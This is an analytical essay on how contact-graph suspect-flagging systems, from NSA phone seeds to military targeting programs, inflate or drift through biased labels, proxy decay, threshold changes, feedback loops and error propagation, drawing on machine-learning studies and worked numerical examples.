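A phone number can be within reach of a seed without being flagged. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board estimated that about 300 seeds a year would put more than 120 million phone numbers in the "corporate store", the NSA's repository of query results, if the seeds' networks did not overlap. The NSA passed only about 2,900 phone identifiers to the FBI and other agencies between May 2006 and May 2009. But the court's orders let analysts search the store using terms that had not met the suspicion standard for seeds, and apply other analytic methods to it. The numbers within reach become a flagged group if a rule treats distance from a seed as enough for suspicion.

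### Estimating membership from an incomplete list

An agency that knows of 1,000 members may assume there are others it has not found, and how many it assumes can affect how many people it flags. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) showed how to estimate the number of undiscovered members under a strong assumption.

Let x stand for a person's features, y = 1 mean that the person is a member, and s = 1 mean that the person is on the list of known members. If the list contains only real members, a person must be a member to be on it, so:

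P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

The assumption, called "selected completely at random", is that every member has the same chance c of being on the list, whatever their features. The last term is then c, which gives:

P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x)

A program can learn the chance that a person is listed by comparing listed people with everyone else. Dividing that chance by c, the share of members who are listed, gives the chance that the person is a member. Suppose the program estimates that someone with Lena's travel and phone habits has a 6 percent chance of being listed. If c is 0.5, her chance of being a member is 12 percent. If c is 0.1, it is 60 percent, and a threshold of 50 percent flags her on the same evidence.

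The same relation holds for the whole population, so the number of listed people is c times the number of members. A list of 1,000 people implies 2,000 members if c is 0.5 and 10,000 if c is 0.1.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the program's listing probabilities over known members left out of its training data. In a simulation with a true c of 0.2, the method gave 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples. The estimate is exact only if the features completely separate members from everyone else. When the two groups look alike, the estimate of c tends to be too low and the implied number of members too high. If c is 0.5 but the program gives known members an average membership chance of only 40 percent, the estimate will be 0.2, and the list of 1,000 will seem to imply 5,000 members instead of 2,000.

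In another test, on protein records, the researchers could check the answer, which an agency usually cannot do. Domain knowledge suggested that about 10 percent of 4,906 unlabelled records belonged to the positive class, but a manual search found 348, or 7 percent.

The assumption fails when investigators find members through their contacts. Suppose there are 2,000 members, half of them in regular touch with earlier suspects. Investigators have listed 80 percent of that half and 20 percent of the rest, so the list has 1,000 names and the overall c is 0.5. Two people each have a 40 percent chance of membership based on their features, but only one is in touch with suspects. That person has a 32 percent chance of being listed, and the other has an 8 percent chance. Dividing both by 0.5 gives estimated membership chances of 64 percent and 16 percent, so the program flags only the person in touch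 with suspects.

This bias also damages the ranking. Under Elkan and Noto's assumption, dividing by c changes every score by the same factor, so the order stays the same and anyone who needs only a ranked list can ignore c. When members' chances of being listed differ, dividing by a single constant can't give the two people in the example equal scores.

The bias can make the estimated number of members too low as well as too high. Most people on the list come from the half that investigators searched most thoroughly, so an estimate of c based on them may be too high, which would make the implied number of members too low. The bias more predictably concentrates suspicion on people who know earlier suspects.

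Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, report that most positive-unlabelled data has some selection bias, because the labelled cases may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive. In their experiments, allowing for this bias improved classifiers even when the labelling process was unknown. But *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes biased labels as particularly challenging. Existing methods either make restrictive assumptions or require a propensity score, the chance that a given member would be on the list. An agency could estimate that score only if it knew how hard it had looked for different kinds of member.

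Contact graphs make the estimate harder still, because standard methods treat each case as independent, while linked people affect one another's scores. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) reports that links between members and non-members blur the differences between them and lead programs to overestimate the share of members among unlabelled people. *Unraveling the Impact of Heterophilic Structures on Graph Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) measures this influence by multiplying the link weights along each path between a member and a non-member, then adding the results for all paths up to a chosen length. A member who mostly calls relatives and shopkeepers outside the group would contribute a lot to this blurring.

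### When flagged people become seeds

Operators create a feedback loop when they reuse flagged people as seeds. Suppose they start with 100 real members as seeds, and the program flags five new people for each seed. If a seed is a member, 40% of the new people are members, compared with 2% if the seed was flagged by mistake.

| Round | Seeds used | Newly flagged | Members among them | Precision |
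|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 members | 500 | 200 | 40 percent |
| 2 | 200 members and 300 others | 2,500 | 430 | 17 percent |

The threshold is the same in both rounds, but precision falls because 300 of the 500 seeds in the second round are mistakes, and they produce 1,500 of the 2,500 new names. If investigators confirmed each person's membership before using them as a seed, the second round would flag only 1,000 people, with precision still at 40 percent. The list would still grow, but only from real members.

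The NSA's telephone programme had a rule for approving seeds, but contact with a suspect could help a number meet it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives the example of a person who, according to intelligence reports, has emailed a known suspect "in furtherance of terrorist activity". If other reports supply that person's phone number, the number qualifies as a seed. Approval expired after a year, or after six months if the NSA reasonably believed that the user was a US person. Mutchler notes, however, that most of the seed numbers the NSA used between 2006 and 2009 did not meet the required standard.

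### Ranked lists and fixed budgets

A ranked list does not have to grow when the system screens more people or everyone's score rises. If investigators examine only the 100 highest-scoring people each month, the group they act on stays at 100, however many others pass a threshold. Those 100 may also include a much higher share of members than the 8 percent in the first example.

This reply holds if the limit applies to the number of people on the list at any one time and a lower rank has no consequences. It fails if investigators keep every old name, since 100 new names a month become 1,200 in a year. It also fails if people below the top 100 face extra surveillance or trouble at checkpoints because of their scores. The limit can also rise if reviews get faster. If software cuts the time needed to review a name from two hours to ten minutes, the same staff can review twelve times as many.

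Feedback can make the choices worse even when the budget is fixed. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled one police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area depends on its share of recorded crime, and the officer can record crime only in the area visited. If the true crime rates are 10 percent and 11 percent, the model eventually sends the officer to the area with the 11 percent rate every time. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on chance, so further visits do not reveal that the areas are the same.

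The researchers also ran the model with crime records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California. When they compared two areas, one should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but the model moved towards sending it all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their model uses areas instead of contacts, but a similar loop could affect a fixed-length list of suspects. If investigators examine only the contacts of known members, every new member they find will be one of those contacts, and a program trained on those results will learn to favour contacts even more. The list can stay at 100 names while investigators find fewer of the members it misses.

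Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the prediction program unchanged. If 90 percent of patrols go to one of two areas, the police should discard 90 percent of the incidents officers discover there, and 10 percent of those discovered in the other area, before updating the program. In the model, this lets the system learn the true ratio of the crime rates. The correction depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. To do something similar with a contact graph, an agency would have to know how likely it was to examine each person, and it would have to recognise members equally well whether or not they knew a suspect.

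## How definitions, features and thresholds drift

Most of the growth described so far can happen under a fixed specification. Specification drift changes whom the program selects and can happen in four ways: the definition of the target widens, the seeds change, a proxy feature stops distinguishing members from other people, or the threshold moves.

As before, y = 1 marks a member of the target class, s = 1 marks someone on the list of known members, and x stands for a person's features, which here include their contacts. The program learns a score f(x) from the listed members and flags everyone whose score is at least the threshold τ.

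| Change | In the notation | What someone who sees only the flagged list would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The definition widens | Who counts as y = 1 | Nothing, until the seeds, features or threshold change to match |
| The seeds change | Who has s = 1, and therefore f | New kinds of people, perhaps on a list of the same length |
| A proxy feature weakens | P(x given y), the spread of features within each class | A longer list if more civilians acquire the trait, or different names if the length is capped |
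| The threshold moves | τ | A longer list that keeps all the old names, or a shorter one that adds none |

Machine-learning researchers call related changes concept drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as the joint distribution P(x, y), and drift as any difference in that distribution between two dates. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) splits the joint distribution into P(x) and P(y given x). If only P(x) changes, some kinds of people become more common, but the chance that a person of each kind is a member stays the same. If P(y given x) changes, that chance changes and the old scores become wrong. A change of threshold is not concept drift in this sense, because the threshold is the operators' choice and not a property of the population.

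### Wider definitions and new seeds

Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law that alters which traits are associated with being a compliant taxpayer. A taxpayer can then fall out of the compliant class without doing anything differently.

A wider definition can also make a program look more accurate. Suppose a program flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 are an armed group's fighters, 300 are its clerks and cooks, and 300 have no role in it. If the target is fighters, precision is 40 percent. If officials redefine the target as anyone who works for the group, precision rises to 70 percent, although the program flags the same people. The same issue arises over the meaning of "Hamas operative" in reports about Lavender, an Israeli military system covered in a later section.

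Adding payroll clerks to the seeds, as in the earlier example, widens the target even if the program's written authorisation still defines it as fighters only. Suppose the seeds are 100 fighters, 60 of whom change phones often and 5 of whom regularly call a bank during office hours. An analyst adds 50 payroll clerks, of whom 5 change phones often and 40 call a bank. The share of seeds who change phones falls from 60 to 43 percent, and the share who call a bank rises from 5 to 30 percent. Once trained on the new list, the program will give higher scores to people who call banks.

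### When a proxy feature stops working

Membership of an armed group is what social scientists call a construct, something they cannot measure directly and must infer from what they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the way designers measure it. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest.

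A proxy can fit reasonably well when designers choose it and badly a year later. In an invented population of 100,000, 1,000 people are fighters, 60 percent of fighters change phones often, and 5 percent of civilians do. Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing this trait in someone:

odds of membership with the trait = odds without that information × P(trait given fighter) / P(trait given civilian)

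The ratio on the right is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. The odds start at 1 to 99, so they rise to 12 to 99, a probability of about 11 percent. Then fighting displaces much of the population. People lose their phones, borrow others and buy whatever SIM works where they end up. Eventually half of all civilians change phones often, while the fighters' habits stay the same.

| | Before displacement | After displacement |
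|---|---|---|
| Fighters who change phones often | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Civilians who change phones often | 4,950 of 99,000 | 49,500 of 99,000 |
| Multiplier on the odds | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance that someone with the trait is a fighter | 10.8 percent | 1.2 percent |

The trait now provides almost no evidence of membership, and ten times as many civilians have it as before. A program trained before the displacement would still multiply a person's odds of membership by 12. It would give each of the 50,100 people with the trait an 11 percent chance of membership, which implies about 5,400 fighters among them when there are 600.

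Programs combine features, so someone whose phone changing alone implies an 11 percent chance of being a fighter can still pass a 50 percent threshold. Suppose half of all fighters and 5 percent of civilians are in regular contact with a known suspect, and that this is unrelated to phone changing within each group. Contact then multiplies the odds of being a fighter by 10, so before the displacement someone with both traits has a 55 percent chance of being one. The program flags about 550 such people, 300 of them fighters. After the displacement, it still gives everyone with both traits a score of 55 percent, but it flags about 2,775 people, of whom only 300 are fighters, so the true chance is 11 percent.

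Someone who saw only the output might conclude from the list's fivefold growth that the armed group was recruiting. If the operators had capped the list at 500 names, drawn at random from people with both traits, its length would not have changed, but the expected number of fighters on it would have fallen from about 274 to 54.

Recruitment is still a possible explanation. Jacobs and Wallach point out that when a measurement changes over time, the construct itself may have changed. A second program is a poor check if it relies on the same proxy. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to agree with those of other programs that use arrests to measure crime, and that agreement would hide the programs' shared weakness. Similarly, two targeting programs that count SIM changes would both go wrong when civilians were displaced.

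A drop in precision does not prove that a proxy has weakened either. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) separates measures that depend on the base rate, such as precision, from those that do not, such as the detection rate. If half the fighters left the area and everyone else behaved as before, the chance that a frequent phone changer was a fighter would fall from 11 to about 6 percent, but the detection rate would stay at 60 percent and the false alarm rate at 5 percent. After the displacement, by contrast, the false alarm rate is 50 percent, which shows that civilian behaviour changed.

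### Moving thresholds and Goodhart's law

A threshold can move without anyone deciding to move it. If commanders ask for 100 new names a day, the threshold is whatever score the hundredth person has. That might be 0.8 on the first day and 0.5 a month later, once the analysts have worked through the people with higher scores.

Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect, because selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this effect when every case whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off is selected. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the paper's simplest model, the score is the true quantity plus random error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, people who score 4 points above average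 are, on average, only 2 points above average in the true quantity.

In that model, a stricter cut-off still finds people with more of the trait. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when very large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, pushing the measure further can be useless or even harmful.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other mechanisms, each of which could affect the phone-changing feature. The relationship may be different at the extremes. A man who uses forty SIMs a month, for example, probably sells them. The agency's own actions may also break the link, for example if soldiers confiscate phones at checkpoints and civilians have to replace them. Finally, the fighters may learn about the feature and adapt. If only 1 percent of them still change phones often, compared with 5 percent of civilians,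 the multiplier falls to 0.2. Changing phones often would then be evidence against membership, but a program that hadn't been updated would still count it as evidence of membership.

### Predictions that change their own evidence

In the checkpoint example, acting on a prediction changes the data that the model later receives. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this performativity in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. Retraining therefore fits a new model to data that the previous one helped to produce.

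In one of their examples, a model predicts an outcome for two equal groups. Without any prediction, the outcome would occur in 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. Acting on a prediction moves a group's rate further from 50 percent, by 30 percent of the gap between the prediction and 50 percent. If the model predicts 60 percent for the first group, acting on that prediction raises the true rate to 63 percent. Retraining raises the prediction to 63 percent, which raises the rate to 63.9 percent, and with repeated retraining both settle at about 64.3 percent. The prediction then matches the true rate, but more than 4 percentage points of that rate exist only because someone acted on the prediction.

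At such a stable point, new data give no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare this to an echo chamber and note that a better model may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never reach a stable point, because the model can swing back and forth forever if the population responds too sharply. Their framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is unlikely in a war that keeps displacing people. It explains how a feedback loop could form around a targeting system, but not how strong the loop would be.

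The policing loop that Ensign and colleagues modelled works even if predictions have no effect on crime, because patrols change only what the police record. Residents' reports weaken the loop, since they come in whether or not an officer is present. In the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the area with less crime should receive about 48 percent of patrols. Without reports, it receives none. The researchers' formula gives it 38 percent if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data, and 46 percent if they carry half.

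For a targeting system, the equivalent of residents' reports would be confirmed cases that investigators found without using the score. Without such cases, the program learns only about people it has already flagged. Prati and de Faria describe the same gap in lending, where a bank learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans.

### Shifting contact graphs

In a contact graph, the links can drift as well as the features. *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of change: in the class sizes, P(Y); in the features within each class, P(X given Y); and in the pattern of links given everyone's class, P(A given Y), where A is the table of links.

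Displacement could change who is linked to whom as much as it changes phone habits. Suppose 1 percent of people are fighters and civilians' contacts are random. A civilian with 20 contacts has an 18 percent chance of knowing at least one fighter. If the same civilian moves to a crowded shelter and has 60 contacts, the chance rises to 45 percent. A rule that flags anyone in contact with a fighter would flag far more civilians, although no civilian had sought a fighter out.

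The same set of contacts can come to indicate a different class. Liu and colleagues cite a proof about artificial networks in which this happens from one graph to the next. Any classifier that treats both graphs the same way misclassifies at least a quarter of the nodes in the second, while the error of a classifier adjusted to the second graph can approach zero as the graph grows. The adjustment requires knowing how the links have changed, but the second graph lacks the labels that would show this.

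People also change class while their contacts stay the same. In *Chasing Label Shifters*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested seven graph neural networks designed for changing graphs. The data included researchers who switched fields, readers who moved between real and fake news, and listeners who changed their main musical genre. Accuracy for people who had just changed class was up to 50 percentage points lower than for everyone else. In the five-genre music data, up to 76 percent of the errors on these people gave them their old genre, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong genres. The models failed most often when a person's neighbours in the graph still belonged to the old class.

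By the same mechanism, a man who leaves an armed group but still phones his brothers in it could keep a high score, and a new recruit with civilian friends could keep a low one. Kim and colleagues improved the results by adding a component that looks for signs of change, but they trained it on records of when people switched, which an agency would rarely have. The news and music graphs link people who read the same article or play the same song, so the behaviour that determines a person's class also creates their links. Family ties would probably change more slowly than these links, which could make the problem worse.

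A study of Bitcoin fraud shows how an overall score can hide a sudden change. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained models on 34 periods of about two weeks each and tested them on the next 15. Fraud made up 11.6 percent of the labelled training transactions, but only 0.3 percent in one test period after the authorities closed several darknet markets. Over the whole test, the best model scored a respectable 0.82 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. But every model whose results Maganti plotted by period did usably well until the closures and then collapsed.

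Maganti attributes the collapse mainly to the falling share of fraud and argues that the models failed mostly by missing fraud. But Prati and de Faria explain that rarity alone does not change a fixed classifier's detection rate. The remaining fraud, or its links, had therefore probably changed too. Maganti found that the features of all transactions together stayed fairly stable, but three fraudulent transactions among 960 would barely affect that comparison.

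The links did not help. The 0.82 came from a model that used a fixed table of features, while the best graph neural network reached 0.69. The table included 71 summaries of neighbouring transactions, so the winning model used some information about contacts. In a separate test, a graph network scored 0.29 with the real links, 0.32 with none and 0.38 with randomly shuffled ones. That test started from a much weaker result than the main one, so it shows that outdated or mixed links can do harm, but not that random links are generally better.

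There is still little evidence about graphs that change naturally. *DRIFT* (2026), a benchmark for learning under gradual change, creates its changes artificially from static graphs, and *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) describes the usual categories of shift as limiting for evolving graphs. Some methods can give warning without new labels, but the method in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) did so only when the change was gradual. The civilian studies show that these failures occur, but not how often they occur in military systems.

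### Drift and recorded changes of policy

Governments can have good reasons to change a specification. For example, an armed group may reorganise, or a court may narrow the definition of a lawful target. A legitimate policy change differs from drift because someone with the authority to make it has approved it, and there is a record of the old rule, the new rule, the date and the reason.

An authorised policy change and unplanned drift can produce identical results. Suppose two agencies run the same program on the same data, and both lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. At one, a minister signed an order explaining the change and estimating how many more people it would affect. At the other, an engineer changed a setting to meet a daily quota. Both lists contain the same names, and even someone with full access to the code would see only that the threshold is now 0.5.

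*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) distinguishes real concept drift, in which the relationship between features and labels changes in the data, from "criterion drift", which comes from the algorithm's choices. Both affect learning in the same way, so a program trained on relabelled examples cannot separate a change in the world from a change in the labelling.

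Proxy drift is harder to record because it involves no decision. When civilians begin to change phones more often, the definition, seeds, features and threshold in the file stay the same. A reviewer can detect the drift from the file only if it includes the original evidence for the feature, such as the 60 percent and 5 percent in the example, so that someone can measure the rates again and compare them with the original figures. If the list has grown fivefold and the file shows no change to the specification, the cause is probably a change in the population or in the data collection.

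Small changes can add up unnoticed if each review compares a system only with its previous version. Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of drift, which is the distance between the starting and ending distributions, from its path length, which is the total movement along the way. If each quarterly review allows the flagged group to grow by 10 percent, the group could more than double in two years. Comparing each version with the one officials originally approved would reveal the full change.

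## Experiments on how errors spread

In a simulated population, researchers know everyone's true class and can see what happens when some of the seeds are wrong. In 2005 Macskassy and Provost ran their relational neighbour program on eleven simulated worlds of about 1,000 to 17,000 people each, generated for a US Department of Defense programme on finding terrorists. The program began with incomplete data on contacts and a list of people tagged as malicious, some of them wrongly, but no list of people known to be innocent. Tagged people kept a score of 1, and everyone else started at 0.01.

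The simulations also imitated an investigation. The program looked up more data on everyone with a tag and rescored the population. It then repeatedly did the same for the 50 highest-scoring people it had not yet examined. It stopped when it had examined everyone or reached its 25th round. The last three columns below show how many of the 100 highest-scoring people were truly malicious.

| World | People | Malicious share | Wrong tags | At the start | After looking up tagged people | At the end |
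|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5048 | 13,756 | 16% | 0% | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| 5049 | 988 | 27% | 0% | 59 | 78 | 100 |
| 5062 | 9,897 | 29% | 0% | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 5065 | 16,046 | 47% | 6% | 93 | 80 | 84 |
| 5066 | 16,743 | 48% | 12% | 55 | 77 | 84 |
| 5063 | 9,998 | 28% | 25% | 56 | 42 | 34 |
| 5046 | 13,236 | 11% | 27% | 21 | 51 | 99 |
| 5053 | 1,002 | 27% | 65% | 21 | 46 | 4 |
| 5056 | 1,022 | 29% | 69% | 22 | 36 | 18 |
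| 5052 | 986 | 28% | 72% | 32 | 45 | 1 |
| 5050 | 1,008 | 31% | 77% | 23 | 44 | 5 |

When every tag was correct, the final top 100 contained only malicious people. With up to about a quarter of the tags wrong, the results varied. World 5046 ended with 99 malicious people in the top 100, while world 5063, with almost the same share of wrong tags, ended with 34. A random draw of 100 people from world 5063 would have contained about 28 malicious people.

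In the four worlds where most tags were wrong, the final ranking was worse than chance. A random sample of 100 people would have included 27 to 31 malicious people, but the program's top 100 included 4, 18, 1 and 5. The ranking had been better than chance after the program looked up the tagged people, so the data it gathered later made the ranking worse.

### Why the ranking turned upside down

Macskassy and Provost explain that the program was in effect spreading knowledge of who was innocent. Most people with a fixed score of 1 were innocent, and innocent people mostly dealt with one another. Reversing the final order would have produced a good ranking in three of the four worlds, but an agency would know to do that only if it already knew that most of its suspects were innocent.

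A short formula shows when wrong tags reverse the evidence. Let u be the share of malicious people who have a tag, v the share of innocent people who have one, and h the share of a person's contacts who are malicious. If tags are spread evenly within each class, the expected share of that person's contacts who have a tag is:

hu + (1 − h)v = v + h(u − v)

Knowing malicious people raises this share only if u is greater than v. In world 5050, knowing malicious people lowered the share, because 33 percent of malicious people had a tag, compared with 49 percent of innocent people.

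That cannot be the whole explanation, because in world 5053 the figures were 42 percent for malicious people and 30 percent for innocent ones. The pattern of contacts probably explains the rest. Malicious people in the simulator communicated as much as others but with far fewer people. Undamped averaging pulls everyone's score towards 1 when there are no innocent seeds, and scores in a closed cell without a tagged member would be among the last to rise, leaving its members near the bottom of the list.

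The same pattern helped the program when most tags were correct. Malicious people divided their communication among few contacts, so their links to one another were strong. Macskassy and Provost attribute the program's tolerance of moderate error to these strong links. The simulator therefore built in the behaviour that the method depends on. It also made between 11 and 48 percent of each population malicious, far above any realistic base rate for terrorism. Macskassy and Provost did not claim that the simulated worlds fully reproduced the limits of real intelligence data. They recommended using the scores as a new source of evidence, and wrote that the accuracy was not high enough on all the data sets to justify direct action.

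They also tested whether information about the individuals themselves would correct the scores. They replaced the uniform starting score of 0.01 with profile scores that averaged 0.55 for malicious people and 0.45 for innocent ones, with much overlap. This barely helped in three worlds and made no difference in the other eight. Even profiles that separated the two groups almost perfectly improved the ranking in only the same three worlds. Repeated averaging had removed the effect of the starting scores, so the results depended only on the tags and the links. Even if Idris had started with near-perfect evidence of his innocence, the program could still have ended up scoring him on his link to his cousin.

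### Errors of learning and errors of inference

A program can learn the right relationship between contacts and class and still make mistakes when it applies that relationship to people whose contacts have no labels. In *Bias/Variance Analysis for Relational Domains*, Neville and Jensen separated errors of learning from errors of inference. They first predicted each person's class while giving the program everyone else's true label, so any mistake had to come from what it had learned. They then hid some or all of the labels and measured the increase in error, which they attributed to inference.

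The researchers divided each kind of error into bias, a consistent deviation from the best possible prediction, and variance, how much predictions differ between runs. The artificial networks had 250 nodes in hidden groups averaging 5 or 25 members. Members of a group tended to share a class and to be linked. The researchers trained three kinds of model on five training sets for each of five test networks, and ran each trained model five times with 0, 30 or 60 percent of the labels known.

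Relational Markov networks, which use belief propagation, had high inference bias when groups were large and links were dense. Neville and Jensen suggest that these models settled on labeling everyone positive in some regions of the network and everyone negative in others. Relational dependency networks had high inference variance when no labels were known and the groups were large but loosely linked. These models start from random labels, and different starting labels could lead to very different final predictions.

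For a suspect list, high variance would mean that two runs on the same data could flag different people. A second run would reveal that problem, but not a bias that leads the program to flag the same wrong neighbourhood every time.

The third kind of model, which first sorts people into groups by their links, made most of its mistakes during learning. It failed to find small groups when many links connected different groups. This bias disappeared when the researchers supplied the true groups.

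Whole regions can also end up in one class when a program learns from its own guesses. In *Composite Likelihood Data Augmentation for Within-Network Statistical Relational Learning*, Pfeiffer, Neville and Bennett studied a method that infers the missing labels, uses them to re-estimate how classes are linked, and then infers the labels again. In networks with few known labels, the guesses often fell mostly into a single class, and the re-estimated settings varied widely instead of converging. This can happen even when the known labels include both classes, so adding a few confirmed innocent people to the seeds would not necessarily prevent it. On four real networks, averaging over many plausible settings gave better predictions than relying on a single estimate, particularly when few labels were known.

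### True labels can spread faster than false ones

Errors sometimes spread more slowly than correct labels. Galstyan and Cohen (2005), in *Inferring useful heuristics from the dynamics of iterative relational classifiers*, treated labelling as an epidemic in which a person catches the guilty label after enough contact with people who already have it. If members of a group are closely linked, the label should spread through the group before it reaches the rest of the population.

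The test simulated 1,200 agents, of whom 50 were known adversaries, 150 were covert adversaries and 1,000 were benign. Two agents were linked if they had attended meetings together, and the link's weight was the number of those meetings. In each round, the program labelled every agent whose links to labelled agents had a total weight of at least a set threshold. It never withdrew a label.

With a threshold of 4, the label spread to almost everyone in a single wave. With a threshold of 6, the number of new labels per round rose, fell and then rose again. Galstyan and Cohen's rule was to stop just before the second rise. At that point the program had found 118 of the 150 covert adversaries and mislabelled 8 of the 1,000 benign agents. When it was left running, it soon labelled everyone.

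A simpler version of their model shows why the second wave is so sudden. They gave 100 covert agents an average of 20 covert contacts each, and 1,000 benign agents an average of 40 benign contacts and 4 covert ones. Suppose agents are labelled once they have ten labelled contacts, and that all the covert agents but none of the benign ones have been labelled so far. By chance, about 0.8 percent of benign agents know ten or more covert agents, so they are labelled next. Other benign agents then have more labelled contacts, and a few more of them reach the threshold.

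| Rounds after the label has reached all covert agents | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benign agents labelled | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 9% | 25% | 89% |

An operator who stopped in the fifth round would see few errors, while one who stopped five rounds later would have flagged almost everybody.

The 118 correct labels and 8 wrong ones give a precision of 94 percent, which depends on adversaries making up 13 percent of the agents without known labels. If only one person in 1,000 were a covert adversary, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 9 percent. In the simulator, only adversaries attended meetings held by adversary organisations, though they could also attend benign meetings. If the members of a real group met mainly at weddings and markets, the label would have many more routes to people outside the group.

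Galstyan and Cohen found the same two waves in a real network of computer-science papers linked by authors and citations. Given only seven of the 344 papers on reinforcement learning, the program achieved an F1 score of 0.66 out of 1 when it stopped before the second wave. Starting with more known papers did not necessarily help, because the label could then spread outside the class from more places. For neural networks, a topic with 1,269 papers, they saw no clear pair of waves. They concluded that the method probably works best when the class is a small part of the network, which would suit a search for an armed group.

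The stopping rule still works only if the armed group is the first community the label fills. If the seeds' relatives are more tightly connected than the group, the first wave could be a family or a village, and the number of new labels in each round would look much the same. A follow-up by Galstyan and Cohen, *Iterative relational classification through three state epidemic dynamics* (2006), added an intermediate "susceptible" state to give operators more control over how fast the label spreads.

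### Choosing the seeds

The stopping rule assumes that investigators have suitable seeds, but how they find their first suspects affects the later results. *Towards Quantifying Sampling Bias in Network Inference* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) compared ten ways of choosing which nodes have known labels. The experiments used artificial networks of 2,000 nodes divided equally between two classes, and varied the share of links within a class from 0 to 100 percent. The program learned how often the classes connected from the chosen nodes and their links, then estimated the other nodes' classes.

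One of the ten methods was snowball sampling, which starts with one person and adds their contacts, then their contacts' contacts, much like an investigation that moves outwards from a first suspect. When about 90 percent of links joined nodes of the same class and 5 percent of nodes had known labels, a snowball sample gave a ranking only slightly better than chance. The sample contained mostly one class, so it gave the program little information about the other. Random samples of the same size did about as badly. Choosing the 5 percent of nodes with the most links gave a perfect ranking, but this requires a map of the whole network.

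In these networks, every method produced a perfect ranking when 30 percent of nodes were labelled. An agency looking for a hidden group is unlikely to know the true class of anywhere near that share of the population. More data on links would not necessarily make up for missing labels, because snowball sampling needed even more known nodes to work well in networks with five times as many links.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also tried to predict gender in a Facebook network of 701 people at the California Institute of Technology. About a third belonged to the less common gender, and friendships crossed gender lines almost as often as they would by chance. Given the genders of a randomly chosen 30 percent of people, the program misclassified 85 percent of the smaller group and 16 percent of the larger one. Its overall error rate was about 39 percent, compared with about a third if it had assigned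 everyone to the larger group.

An armed group would be a far smaller minority, so a program trained on representative examples of both classes might miss most of its members. A program with only guilty seeds tends to make the opposite mistake, raising everyone's score. Changing the seeds can therefore change the direction of the errors as well as their number.

### Using the most certain evidence first

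One way to limit the spread of errors is to give uncertain guesses less influence. McDowell, Gupta and Aha (2009), in *Cautious Collective Classification*, call this cautious inference. Their main example is a variant of iterative classification, which updates everyone's label in each round. The ordinary version uses every guess from the start. The cautious version works as follows:

1. It guesses each person's class from that person's own features.
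2. It makes new guesses using those features and only the known labels among the person's contacts.
3. It then adds the most confident tenth of its guesses to the evidence and guesses again.
4. In each later round it uses another tenth, until it uses them all. A label can still change at any point.

The researchers tested this on artificial networks with 250 nodes and five classes, running 25 trials for each setting. With 10 percent of labels known, caution raised accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points at moderate homophily and by 9 to 12 points at high homophily. Strong homophily makes contacts more informative, but it also makes a wrong guess about a contact more damaging. Caution added 6 or 7 points when personal features were fairly informative and 20 points when they were weak.

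Caution helped less as more labels were known, and its advantage disappeared when about 80 percent were known. In most cases the degree of caution mattered more than the choice of algorithm. This fits the earlier suggestion that Galstyan and Cohen's hard labels did well because they were given only to the most strongly connected people.

The results on real data were less consistent. Caution clearly helped on two networks of research papers, where linked papers usually shared a topic. It gave no clear benefit on a set of 645 terrorist incidents, which the program sorted by type of attack using links between incidents in the same place. Location was a poor predictor of the type of attack, so the links provided little evidence to use cautiously.

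Dallachiesa, Aggarwal and Palpanas (2014), in *Node Classification in Uncertain Graphs*, studied networks in which each link has only a certain probability of being real. False links connect distant parts of a network, so wrong labels spread faster. One of their programs starts with the most probable links and chooses how many others to use by testing its accuracy on known labels that it has set aside. In a phone graph, this approach might delay using a link based on a single call, which could be a misdial.

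Neither remedy protects against a wrong seed label. Cautious inference treats known labels as the most certain evidence and relies on them most heavily at the start. If Idris's cousin were on the list by mistake, a cautious program would rely on that wrong label before any of its own guesses.

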